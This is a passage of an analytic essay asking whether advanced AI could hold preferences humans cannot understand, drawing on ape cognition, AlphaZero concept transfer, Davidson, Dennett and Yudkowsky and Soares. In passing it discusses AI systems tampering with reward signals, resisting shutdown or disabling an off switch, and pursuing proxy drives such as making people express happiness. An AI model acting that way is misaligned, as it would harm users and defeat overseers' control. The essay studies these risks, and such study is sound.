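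De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its theories change. He rejects this because the agent's builders care about the world, and an agent that cared only about a signal might tamper with it.

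One reader objected that an agent built entirely around one ontology could never abandon it. Such an agent would either become more and more confused or build a model of quantum physics out of its old concepts, and its old goal would still apply. The reader also doubted that designers would ever write an AI's goal and its model of the world in the same terms. Today's language models support that doubt, since they learn their concepts during training and their developers do not assign values to a list of situations. De Blanc warned that programmers might not understand an ontology that an agent had learned from experience. In that case, the agent could translate its goal faithfully through any number of ontological crises even though its programmers had never been able to understand that goal.

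### Apes and pointing fingers

Psychologists have tested how well one species works out what a more capable one wants. In the standard test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers and points to that container. Human infants understand the gesture at 12 to 14 months. Chimpanzees will look where the arm is pointing, but in most studies they then choose a container more or less at random.

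In *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, Hare and Tomasello (2004) ran four experiments that compared helpful humans or chimpanzees with competing ones. In the best-known comparison, a human either pointed to the food to help the chimpanzee or reached for it without success. The two gestures looked much alike. The chimpanzees found the food when the human was competing for it but not when the human was helping.

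On one interpretation, this is a real example of premise 2. Chimpanzees understand wanting food for oneself, because they do it, but they have no concept of wanting to inform somebody else. The human's preference concerned only things the chimpanzee could recognise (an ape, a container and a piece of food), but the chimpanzee could not recognise the motive.

Herrmann and Tomasello (2006), in *Apes' and children's understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, tested this interpretation with ten chimpanzees and two bonobos. One experimenter, who had earlier let the apes take food, pointed to the correct cup and spoke in a friendly voice. Another, who had earlier snatched food away, held out a palm towards the correct cup and told the ape not to take it. The apes chose correctly 56 per cent of the time after the friendly gesture, which was not reliably better than chance, and 69 per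 cent after the prohibition. Children aged 18 months showed the same pattern, and those aged 24 months showed the opposite. Apparently the apes could infer that someone would forbid a cup only if it held something good.

Later evidence is more mixed. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos with two pieces of banana in plain view. For half the apes, the experimenter pointed to the piece they could have, and they chose it 69 per cent of the time. For the other half, he pointed to the piece they could not have, and they chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time, which is below chance. The apes may have been drawn to whatever he pointed at, which could explain why they succeeded with helpful gestures even if they didn't understand his motive. But it could not explain why the apes in the earlier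 studies ignored helpful pointing.

The 2004 comparison also changed the effort required of the apes, along with the human's motive. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports the criticism that in the competitive version, the apes had to open a transparent panel before they could choose. A wrong choice therefore wasted more effort, which may have led them to pay more attention.

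Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to the way researchers compare apes with children. The children in these studies usually come from Western, postindustrial societies and have spent their lives among people who point at things. The apes are captives that have grown up without that kind of social life. If the two groups perform differently, researchers can't tell from these studies whether the cause is species or upbringing. Leavens and colleagues compare this to the error of psychologists who once treated differences in test scores between human groups as inborn, although the groups had been prepared very differently for the tests.

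A recent experiment suggests that chimpanzees may have failed earlier pointing tests because they were not paying attention. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, gave nine sanctuary chimpanzees a key that would open one of two boxes, one of which held tools they needed to get some grapes. When the experimenter pointed silently, the chimpanzees chose the right box in 53 per cent of trials. When the experimenter also called the chimpanzee's name and made the grunts that chimpanzees make over food, they were right in 73 per cent. When the experimenter grunted and looked but did not point, they were right in 46 per cent, so the noise alone did not help. The 73 per cent rate is between those of 14- and 18-month-old children in similar tests.

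Nine animals is a small sample, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the name from that of the grunts. But these chimpanzees had only occasional contact with people, so they are unlikely to have learned about pointing from them. Melis and colleagues think chimpanzees looking for food don't watch anyone who isn't a rival. If so, researchers spent decades mistaking a lack of attention for a missing concept. Humans who fail to make sense of an AI could likewise conclude that they lack a concept when they have it but are attending to the wrong things.

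### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence from a case in which humans are the less capable party. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without training on human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

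They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction among the activity levels of the network's artificial neurons. When AlphaZero chooses a line of play, it also considers worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction along which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected lines at every step. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of a rejected one, they solved

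$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, favours directions involving few neurons. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece. The researchers focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, in order to find difficult ideas.

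This produced many directions, most of them not useful for teaching. The first filter tested whether another player could learn the concept. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Only 2.4 per cent of the concepts passed. The second filter kept those that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than in human games, and removed 27 per cent of what remained.

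Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
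|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, since the group was tiny and some puzzles may have been harder than others. The lessons may also have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. The researchers checked for general learning in the student networks by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they didn't run the same check with the grandmasters.

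One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved the same bishop two squares further, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This detour, which seems to waste a move, drew the pawn forward and weakened the defences around Black's king. Several moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if the pawn had not advanced.

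Each part of that plan is familiar. Players have always tried to provoke weaknesses, and they sometimes sacrifice queens. The combination was new, as was the type of position in which AlphaZero used it. Schut and colleagues struggled to put the concept into words, and concede that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. So people can partly learn to use a concept before anyone can define it. They could then predict some of an agent's choices without being able to state what it prefers.

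The study supports premise 2 to the extent that AlphaZero had ideas the best human players lacked. It also shows that these players could learn at least some of those ideas with a few hours of study. It can't show how many they would fail to learn, because the researchers discarded any concept that another network could not learn. Much of what they discarded was probably useless or applied to a single position, but they would also have discarded a valuable concept that no student could learn. No experiment on teachable concepts could show whether there are concepts humans can never learn.

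All of AlphaZero's new concepts also concern how to win. Before seeing any puzzles, the grandmasters knew that its final preference was to win, so they knew what each strange move was for. Yampolskiy compares a superintelligence explaining itself to an adult who must either simplify or lie when a five-year-old asks where babies come from. AlphaZero's lessons involved neither, but its students were experts who already understood chess and shared the goal of winning.

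### Whether capable minds end up with the same concepts

AlphaZero had many familiar concepts as well as new ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, found that researchers could read many human chess concepts off the trained network fairly accurately, though its training never rewarded human-like thinking. The most likely explanation is that these concepts help any player win. If human concepts about the wider world are similarly useful to any agent, a more capable AI might describe the world in much the same terms as humans do, and premise 2 would rarely apply.

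John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has developed this idea under the name of *natural abstractions*. No one could track every molecule in a litre of air, but almost everything about the air that matters a short distance away depends on a few summaries, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the world is like this. A mind that wants to make predictions with limited resources will look for such summaries, and since they depend on the world and not on the mind, different minds should find the same ones. An AI would then also have concepts of trees, cars and temperatures.

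In 2024 Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to this hypothesis. He thought he would share a good deal of Yudkowsky's pessimism if an AI's concepts turned out to be alien. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that the language model GPT-3 was probably "incredibly alien" inside, but his reply to Wentworth was milder. He expected an AI to have recognisable concepts for predicting the natural world, and would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons. He expected concepts about action to differ more from ours, and *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, to differ most.

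Yudkowsky's example was "easy to understand". People use the phrase as if it described the thing understood, but it also depends on how much effort a human mind needs to understand it. An AI that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective in this way. He expects humans and AI to agree most about electrons, which few people have final preferences about, and least about the things people care about most.

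About eighteen months later, Wentworth replied that an AI would of course not use "easy to understand" as people do when they think about their own work, but it might well need the concept to predict people, whose behaviour depends on what they find easy. He also expected the first important uses of powerful AI to be in science and engineering, where reflective concepts matter less. Their positions are now closer than they first seemed, since both expect shared concepts for the physical world and think an AI could represent a human concept without giving it the role it has in a human mind. They still differ over how many of the concepts that matter for controlling an AI are reflective.

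*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality as they get better, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The researchers gave images to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the two kinds of model treated the same items as similar. Language models that were better at their own task agreed more with the vision models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

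Later tests have both strengthened and narrowed the hypothesis. In 2025, Jha and colleagues showed that they could translate between the internal codes of different text models without learning from any matched examples. In the best cases, the translated code pointed in nearly the same direction as the true one, with a similarity of 0.92 out of 1. That would be hard to explain if the models had organised language in unrelated ways. In 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that some popular measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the models still matched in which items they placed close together. For example, two models would both place a wolf near a dog, but might differ in how they place animals as a whole relative to everything else.

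All of these models learned from pictures and text that people chose to produce, so they may be similar because their training data was similar. AlphaZero is a better test in this respect, though chess is a narrow domain that humans designed. Measures of similarity also average over many items, so two models could match on nearly everything and still differ over one distinction, which is all that premise 2 requires. The evidence makes it unlikely that an AI's ontology would be entirely alien, but it doesn't rule out a few important concepts that people lack. Those would be most likely in areas where AI has gone furthest beyond human knowledge.

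### Shared concepts and bad goals

If Wentworth is right, an AI's preferences should be easier to state. Researchers could hope to find and recognise the concept an AI is aiming at, which would remove some of the ambiguity left by observing its behaviour. Wentworth also hopes that if a future AI had a distinct part that searched for plans, engineers might be able to find the target of the search and replace it with another concept the AI already has.

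Sharing human concepts would not make an AI's own goal likely to be good. An AI that wanted paperclips would share the human concept of a paperclip. A con artist understands what the victim wants and uses that understanding to take the victim's money. An AI would need some representation of people's values to predict their behavior well. Whether that representation also guided the AI's choices would depend on how the AI came to have its goals.

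People may fail to understand a preference even when they know every concept it uses. It might combine those concepts with so many exceptions and conditions that no one could hold it in mind, much as AlphaZero's plans combine familiar ideas in ways that grandmasters miss. A preference that depends on an alien concept need not be dangerous, though. An AI might care about some property of prime numbers that no mathematician has thought of, and be content to study it on a single computer. That AI would be harder to understand than one that wanted all the world's steel for paperclips, but less dangerous.

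## Whether any preference could be beyond human understanding in principle

If an AI cared about an undiscovered property of prime numbers, no living mathematician could say what it wanted, though mathematicians might later discover the property. An AI might also want something that people could never understand, however long they studied it. The philosopher Donald Davidson's view of the mind implies that this second idea makes no sense. He held that having beliefs and desires means being open to interpretation, and that interpreters can succeed only with minds broadly like their own.

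### Davidson's argument

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and at no other time. He probably means that it is raining, but that guess assumes he has noticed the rain. You can't know what Kurt means without knowing what he believes, or vice versa.

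Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that interpreters can break into this circle only by assuming at the start that the speaker agrees with them about most things, an assumption he calls *charity*. They can find disagreements later, but only against a background of agreement. For example, if a friend with good eyesight calls a passing ketch a "yawl", you would probably conclude that the friend uses the word differently, not that the friend can't see where the sails are.

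What people say also depends on what they want, so an interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together. By the same reasoning, most of the speaker's desires have to make sense to the interpreter. Someone who could make no sense at all of a machine's behaviour would therefore have no evidence that it had any desires, including strange ones.

Davidson's principle of charity serves much the same purpose as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think observers need. But Davidson also doesn't think there is a hidden fact for observers to uncover with such assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that his view implies there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

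Davidson supports his conclusion with an argument about truth. The beliefs of a mind with concepts wholly unlike ours would be mostly true but impossible to translate into a human language. Davidson doubts that anyone understands what "true" means here. We explain truth for German with sentences like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German. He thinks "true" has no meaning without such a translation.

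This shows that people could not write out a theory of truth for such a language, but it doesn't obviously follow that its speakers say nothing true. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* also objects that Davidson gives little explicit justification for his view of interpretation, and that what he does give depends on the view itself.

Davidson noticed that writers who claim to have found alien ways of thinking describe them in familiar words. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that the Hopi language contained a metaphysics English could not match, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. Davidson would likewise take the lack of any example of an incomprehensible preference as a sign that none exist. But nobody could give an example even if such preferences existed, so the lack of one isn't evidence for either side.

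### Partial failures of translation

Premise 2 requires only that the observer's concepts cannot express some of the agent's possible preferences. The others may be as ordinary as wanting hay, so the agent's mind need not be wholly alien. Davidson accepts that a language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and says people can recognise such a gap when it is small and they can translate what surrounds it. He denies that the speakers then have different conceptual schemes, because we could attribute the difference to their beliefs instead of their concepts. Whichever description is right, the observer still can't state the preference.

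An AI that spoke fluent English would easily meet Davidson's requirement, especially if Wentworth is right that different minds tend to find the same concepts. Interpreters could agree with it about rain, boats and most of what it wanted, and still fail to understand a few of its preferences. Those few could be important, because Davidson's argument only limits how much of an AI's mind could be alien to us.

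Davidson also says in passing that he will neglect cases where translation works better in one direction than the other. A large capability gap would probably produce such cases. For example, a farmer can describe every situation a cow can tell apart, but not the other way round.

Davidson considers a chain of translations. Suppose people can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but people cannot translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how people would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If a Saturnian seemed to say so, people might wonder whether they had misunderstood. This doubt is reasonable, but evidence could reduce it. If Saturnians who had talked to Plutonians repeatedly predicted correctly what the Plutonians would do next, people would have reason to think that Plutonian was a language. Similarly, one AI might convince people that it understood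 another AI's preferences, even if it could not explain them.

### Patterns that some observers miss

The philosopher Daniel Dennett connected preferences more directly with prediction. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) summarises his view that any object counts as an *intentional system* if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. A chess program qualifies because its opponent can usefully assume that it wants to win. Dennett calls this method the *intentional stance* and estimates that in chess it can usually rule out about 90 per cent of the legal moves.

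Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes clear that a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. This matters for premise 2, which the test seems to threaten because a preference that helped nobody predict anything would not count. He uses pictures made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. Random errors spoil some of the pictures more than others. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits can identify one dot among 900, so the list takes 90 bits.

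Dennett argues that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If the same dots were written out as a string of letters and digits, they would look random to people, but the pattern would still be there. He adds that creatures with different senses or interests might easily see patterns that we can't.

Suppose a machine goes through every whole number up to a million and accepts only the primes. Recording each choice takes a million bits, but a program that picks out the primes needs only a few hundred. A child who cannot yet divide might notice that the machine accepts only odd numbers after 2, but would find the rest of its choices baffling. On Dennett's account, the machine's preference for primes would be real even if only such children ever watched it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post about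 Dennett's view, also treats how well the intentional stance works for a given observer as an objective fact, so the same machine could be predictable to a mathematician but not to the child.

### Interpretable by whom?

A defender of Davidson could say that a preference must be interpretable by someone, though not necessarily by humans. But if that someone could be an ideal interpreter with perfect knowledge and endless patience, the requirement doesn't count against premise 2, which is about human observers.

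If an agent could have only those preferences that ordinary humans can understand, what it wants would depend on how clever everyone else is. Suppose a mathematician hopes to prove a theorem, and an illness then permanently reduces everyone else to a mental age of nine. It would be absurd to say that she stopped hoping to prove it when the last other person who could understand it fell ill.

In the sixth chapter of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), which criticises Davidson, Thomas Nagel imagines a world where nobody develops past a mental age of nine. Its inhabitants can speak and reason, but they cannot come to understand general relativity. If one of them suspected that some of reality would always be beyond their understanding, the suspicion would make sense and be true. We may be in the same position relative to some cleverer being. People suit Nagel's purpose better than cows would, because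 Davidson doubted that creatures without language have beliefs at all.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks Nagel explains why this conclusion is intuitive but doesn't answer Davidson's argument about truth, which Nagel never discusses. Edward offers a different reply, using the example of a child who knows the rules of chess, watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child will only ever understand the simplest cases. Yet the child has every concept in the explanation, such as king and move. So even if every truth can be expressed in a human language, as Davidson claims, people might not be able to understand all the sentences.

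A preference that could only be stated in a ten-thousand-page English sentence would be a similar case. It would not strictly be an example of premise 2, but it would still be illegible if nobody could use the sentence to predict the AI's choices.

These examples concern truths about the world, while the argument about AI concerns what an agent wants. In *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward extends Nagel's reasoning to minds. A philosopher might discover a feature of the minds of people with a mental age of nine that those people could not conceive of. Likewise, we may be unable to conceive of some features of our own minds, or of an AI's.

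### Closed minds and universal explainers

McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, so it would remain puzzled by everything atoms explain. He argues that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

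In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any being could explain. He compares them to general-purpose computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory. A superhuman being might think faster and remember more, but people could use machines to make up the difference. Deutsch considers the idea of a world that only superhumans could understand little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

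Dennett is also suspicious of the limits McGinn proposes, but does not go as far as Deutsch. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of a book by McGinn, he accepts that some things might forever defy human understanding, but finds the case that consciousness is one of them very thin. He says an unaided brain could not grasp even long division, but people manage it with pencil and paper. He also thinks the monkey is a poor comparison, because it can't understand questions about electrons and so isn't baffled by them. He challenges McGinn to find a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

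Edward's child would meet that challenge, if such a child exists. People are in a similar position when they study the long wins that computers have found in chess endgames. They know what it means to force a win but see no plan in the moves. People can also ask what an AI wants, which puts them closer to the child than to the monkey.

Deutsch could reply that the child needs only more memory to understand the checkmate. But Edward takes Nagel's "us" to include only people whose mental faculties are roughly comparable to Nagel's, so someone with a vastly better memory might not qualify. Deutsch and Nagel might then agree about what unaided humans can understand, and disagree about whether an enhanced human is still one of "us".

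Deutsch's comparison with computers also doesn't prove his claim. Someone who worked through every step of a superintelligent program on paper would arrive at its decision, but might not see why the decision was good. Deutsch has to assume that there is always an explanation of those steps that people could follow, and nobody has proved that.

*Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, says he believes we are either not smart enough or smart in the wrong way, and suggests that these may amount to the same thing. The difference would matter to people overseeing an AI, because better tools could help someone who kept losing track of an explanation but not someone whose mind could never form one of its concepts.

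### What people can understand in time

Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand with unlimited time and memory. It doesn't show that someone who has to approve an AI's plan by Friday could understand it by then. Yampolskiy similarly says that humans might in theory be able to comprehend any explanation given infinite time, but in practice would fail to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations.

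Suppose an AI explains a decision in a billion simple steps. A person who checked one step a second for eight hours a day would need about 95 years. A thousand people could share the work and finish in about five weeks, but each would read only a thousandth of the explanation, so none would understand the whole.

Machines can do some of the checking, just as proof-checking software can confirm that a mathematical proof nobody can follow is correct. That is useful because mathematicians understand the theorem, which is usually much shorter than the proof. An illegible preference is more like a theorem that nobody understands, so people would not know what they had confirmed. They might still be able to check a consequence they could state, such as whether the AI would ever disable its own off switch.

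Whether people can check an AI therefore depends on what they can understand in the time available. Even if Deutsch is right, they might need longer than civilisation has lasted to understand one of its goals, and even if McGinn is right, the properties that human minds cannot grasp may be ones that no AI cares about. Their disagreement does affect which remedies are worth trying, because tools that reduce the time and memory needed for understanding could eventually close every gap that Deutsch allows, but not the kind McGinn describes.

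### Yampolskiy's definition

Yampolskiy defines incomprehensibility to mean that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some of an intelligent system's decisions. He shows how demanding this standard is with the example of a program that approves or refuses mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and its weight would be accurate but of little use. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be easy to understand but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

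By this standard, people don't understand each other either. A fully accurate explanation of why your neighbour bought a dog might have to cover billions of nerve cells. Yampolskiy largely accepts this. He notes that most people cannot explain how they recognise faces, and suggests that the limits on explanation apply to all sufficiently complex minds. But then the limits don't depend on one mind being more capable than another, and you can still know that your neighbour wanted a dog.

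In one argument, Yampolskiy treats explaining a decision as compressing data without losing any of it. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all, and any method can shorten fewer than one in 500 of them by ten bits or more. Some decisions may therefore have no accurate explanation shorter than a full description of the AI and its data.

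This argument doesn't establish that any *preferences* are incomprehensible. On Dennett's account, when we say what an agent wants, we describe a pattern in its behaviour more briefly than we could by listing everything it does. If nobody could describe the behaviour more briefly, even in principle, it would contain no such pattern and so would be no evidence of a preference. A preference might still have a short description in the AI's concepts and none in ours, but we can't show that by counting strings.

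Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof. If we match decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. He concedes that this matching may not preserve what the decisions are about. The two cases also differ because an AI reaches each decision in a finite number of steps, which someone could in principle write down, while an unprovable statement has no proof to write down.

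Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it cannot fully understand a mind with many more. But people can understand how a mechanical counter works no matter how many digits it has, and a counter with enough digits would have more states than a human brain.

Yampolskiy sets such a high standard because he thinks anything less than complete safety is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He concludes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can make advanced AI safer but never 100 per cent safe. A simplified explanation can omit what matters. If the mortgage program refused people because of their race, an explanation that mentioned only their income and savings would conceal it. But an auditor can rule that out by learning whether race affected the decision, without knowing the exact weight of all hundred facts.

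Measuring understanding by degrees would be more informative than Yampolskiy's definition, under which a chess engine and a superintelligence would both count as incomprehensible. Researchers could give people a week to study an AI's account of its goals, then test how often they predicted its choices correctly and how serious their mistakes were. The results would probably be very different for the two systems.

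## Which preferences training would actually produce

Even if some preferences are beyond human understanding, an AI might never hold any of them. Premise 4, that advanced AI will hold such preferences, therefore needs an argument about what training produces.

The best-known candidate answer comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. They argue for it in the fourth chapter, *You Don't Get What You Train For*, and defend it in a long online supplement.

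### From behaviour to drives

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the weights start out random. A training program gives the model some text, checks its output against the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. The program repeats this procedure, called *gradient descent*, billions of times. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people approve of, but no one writes into the model what it should want at any stage.

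Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different inner drives could lead to the behaviour that training rewards. Suppose developers reward a chatbot when users seem pleased with its answers. Any of these drives might earn a high score:

| What the chatbot wants | What it does in training | What it might do with far more power |
|---|---|---|
| Users to be better off | Gives helpful answers | Helps people in new ways |
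| Users to express happiness | Gives helpful answers | Drugs people so that they express happiness |
| Replies with an upbeat rhythm | Gives helpful answers | Replaces users with programs that write upbeat replies |

While the chatbot can only write answers, all three drives score equally well, so developers cannot use the score to select the one they want. They are in much the same position as the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, who cannot tell from an engine's moves whether it wants to win. The drives lead to different behavior when the chatbot gains new options. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ChatGPT may already be pursuing something like the third drive, though they think a mixture too complicated for anyone to guess is more likely.

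Their main evidence that this can happen is human evolution. Prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but they inherited a liking for sweetness rather than a desire for calories. Both led people to the same foods until chemists invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. Soares made the same point about Oreos and Doritos on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a small gap between what people pursued and what kept them healthy became large once they had better technology.

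*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science, objects that evolution selected for reproduction, not for eating calories. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar makes people obese and less fertile, so sucralose may bring them closer to what evolution selected for. That is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't apply to birth control, which the supplement also mentions. People who use contraception satisfy their sex drive while deliberately preventing the reproduction it evolved to produce.

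### Ice cream and bear fat

The book's most memorable example concerns aliens who visit Earth long before civilisation and try to predict what humans will like to eat. It has four steps:

1. The aliens see that human bodies run on chemical energy, which people get from fat and sugar, and that they also need salt.
2. They infer that evolution will have given people a taste for all three.
3. They look for the food that best fits this description, and predict that people will love raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes.
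4. People go on to fill their supermarkets with ice cream.

The aliens knew exactly what the "training" rewarded but still failed to predict what people would make once they could make almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers will be no better at predicting what their AIs will prefer.

One reader wondered whether the aliens were wrong and bought a jar of bear fat, rendered rather than raw to avoid parasites. About ten people at a residency for bloggers tried it with honey and salt, and six of them scored it and ice cream out of 10. Both averaged 8.5. Three of the six preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both full marks.

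The sample was a tiny group of volunteers willing to eat bear fat, and they were comparing a novelty in front of them with a memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that the snack was hardly a popular supermarket treat. Other readers thought the aliens could have predicted its unpopularity too, because people can farm cows but not bears, and because a bowlful of pure fat makes most people feel sick. One sceptic answered that such explanations are easy to find afterwards, and asked for a similar prediction whose outcome the predictor did not already know.

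The aliens in the experiment were right that people enjoy fat, sugar and salt together, which is the final preference in this example. Ice cream is one way to satisfy that preference, and people's choice of it depended on cattle, freezers and shops. So someone who knows how a mind came about may predict its final preferences fairly well but be unable to predict what it will build to satisfy them.

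A taste for ice cream is also easy to understand. Aliens who expected humans to prefer bear fat would see their mistake after a short explanation of cows and freezers. The example therefore supports part of the argument's conclusion, that humans may be unable to *anticipate* an AI's goals, but it doesn't support premise 4, which requires preferences that humans could not grasp even after the AI revealed them.

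### What training tells us

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) suspects that knowing how a mind was selected or trained tells us something about what it will want later. The passages he quotes from the book differ in strength. One says there will be no "simple, predictable relationship" between what developers ask for and what an AI ends up wanting, while another calls a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict". The bear fat example suggests that the first claim is easier to defend, since an observer can still learn a good deal from a complicated relationship.

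Hanson also thinks the book's argument proves too much. Culture and natural selection will change human descendants too, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to lead joyless lives and kill anyone weaker. A reply beneath his post compares values to a car engine. Most ways of banging iron together don't produce an engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can improve one without ruining it. Likewise, people who value fun can take care to pass that value on, whereas random changes would destroy it. This answers Hanson's point about descendants if they are careful and skilled enough. But AI training is neither random nor guided by a blueprint, so the comparison doesn't settle how much developers can predict.

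Yudkowsky and Soares often support their pessimism by appealing to how many goals are possible, but that number doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce. Suppose an AI will face 20 situations with two options in each, and training covers only ten of them. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to behave in the other ten, all consistent with the training. If developers would approve of only one, and each were equally likely, they would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it. But as with the farmer's rankings, nothing justifies treating them as equally likely. Training tends to find patterns that are easy for the network to represent, and a network that already has the concept of what a user means can cover all 20 situations with the single rule "do what the user meant".

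Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, thinks today's models do have such concepts. He points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it learns what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" before anyone rewards it for being so. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make people want to spread their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of a gene.

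Carlsmith finds some support for this in how models behave. Fairly basic training has produced assistants that act in recognisably human ways, even in situations somewhat unlike their training. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly seemed to pursue things people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. He complains that pessimists learn from every strange incident but not from the much larger number of ordinary ones. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that a model's motives would look very strange to anyone who really understood them, although he doubts this would make the model unsafe.

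On a supplement page about AIs trained on human data, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human writing makes an AI more likely to care about human ideas, but say this hardly helps. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with someone correcting their typos, instead of the works of Shakespeare. The monkeys are astronomically more likely to succeed, but they still won't. Human concepts may likewise become part of an AI's drives without making it care about people in exactly the right way.

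That reply is about whether an AI's preferences would be good, while premise 4 is about whether people could understand them, which requires a much looser match. An AI that wanted some distorted version of honesty might be a disaster, but people could probably say roughly what it wanted. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, Carlsmith's argument still counts against premise 4. It would fail only if the human concepts were mixed with so many others that nobody could describe the result.

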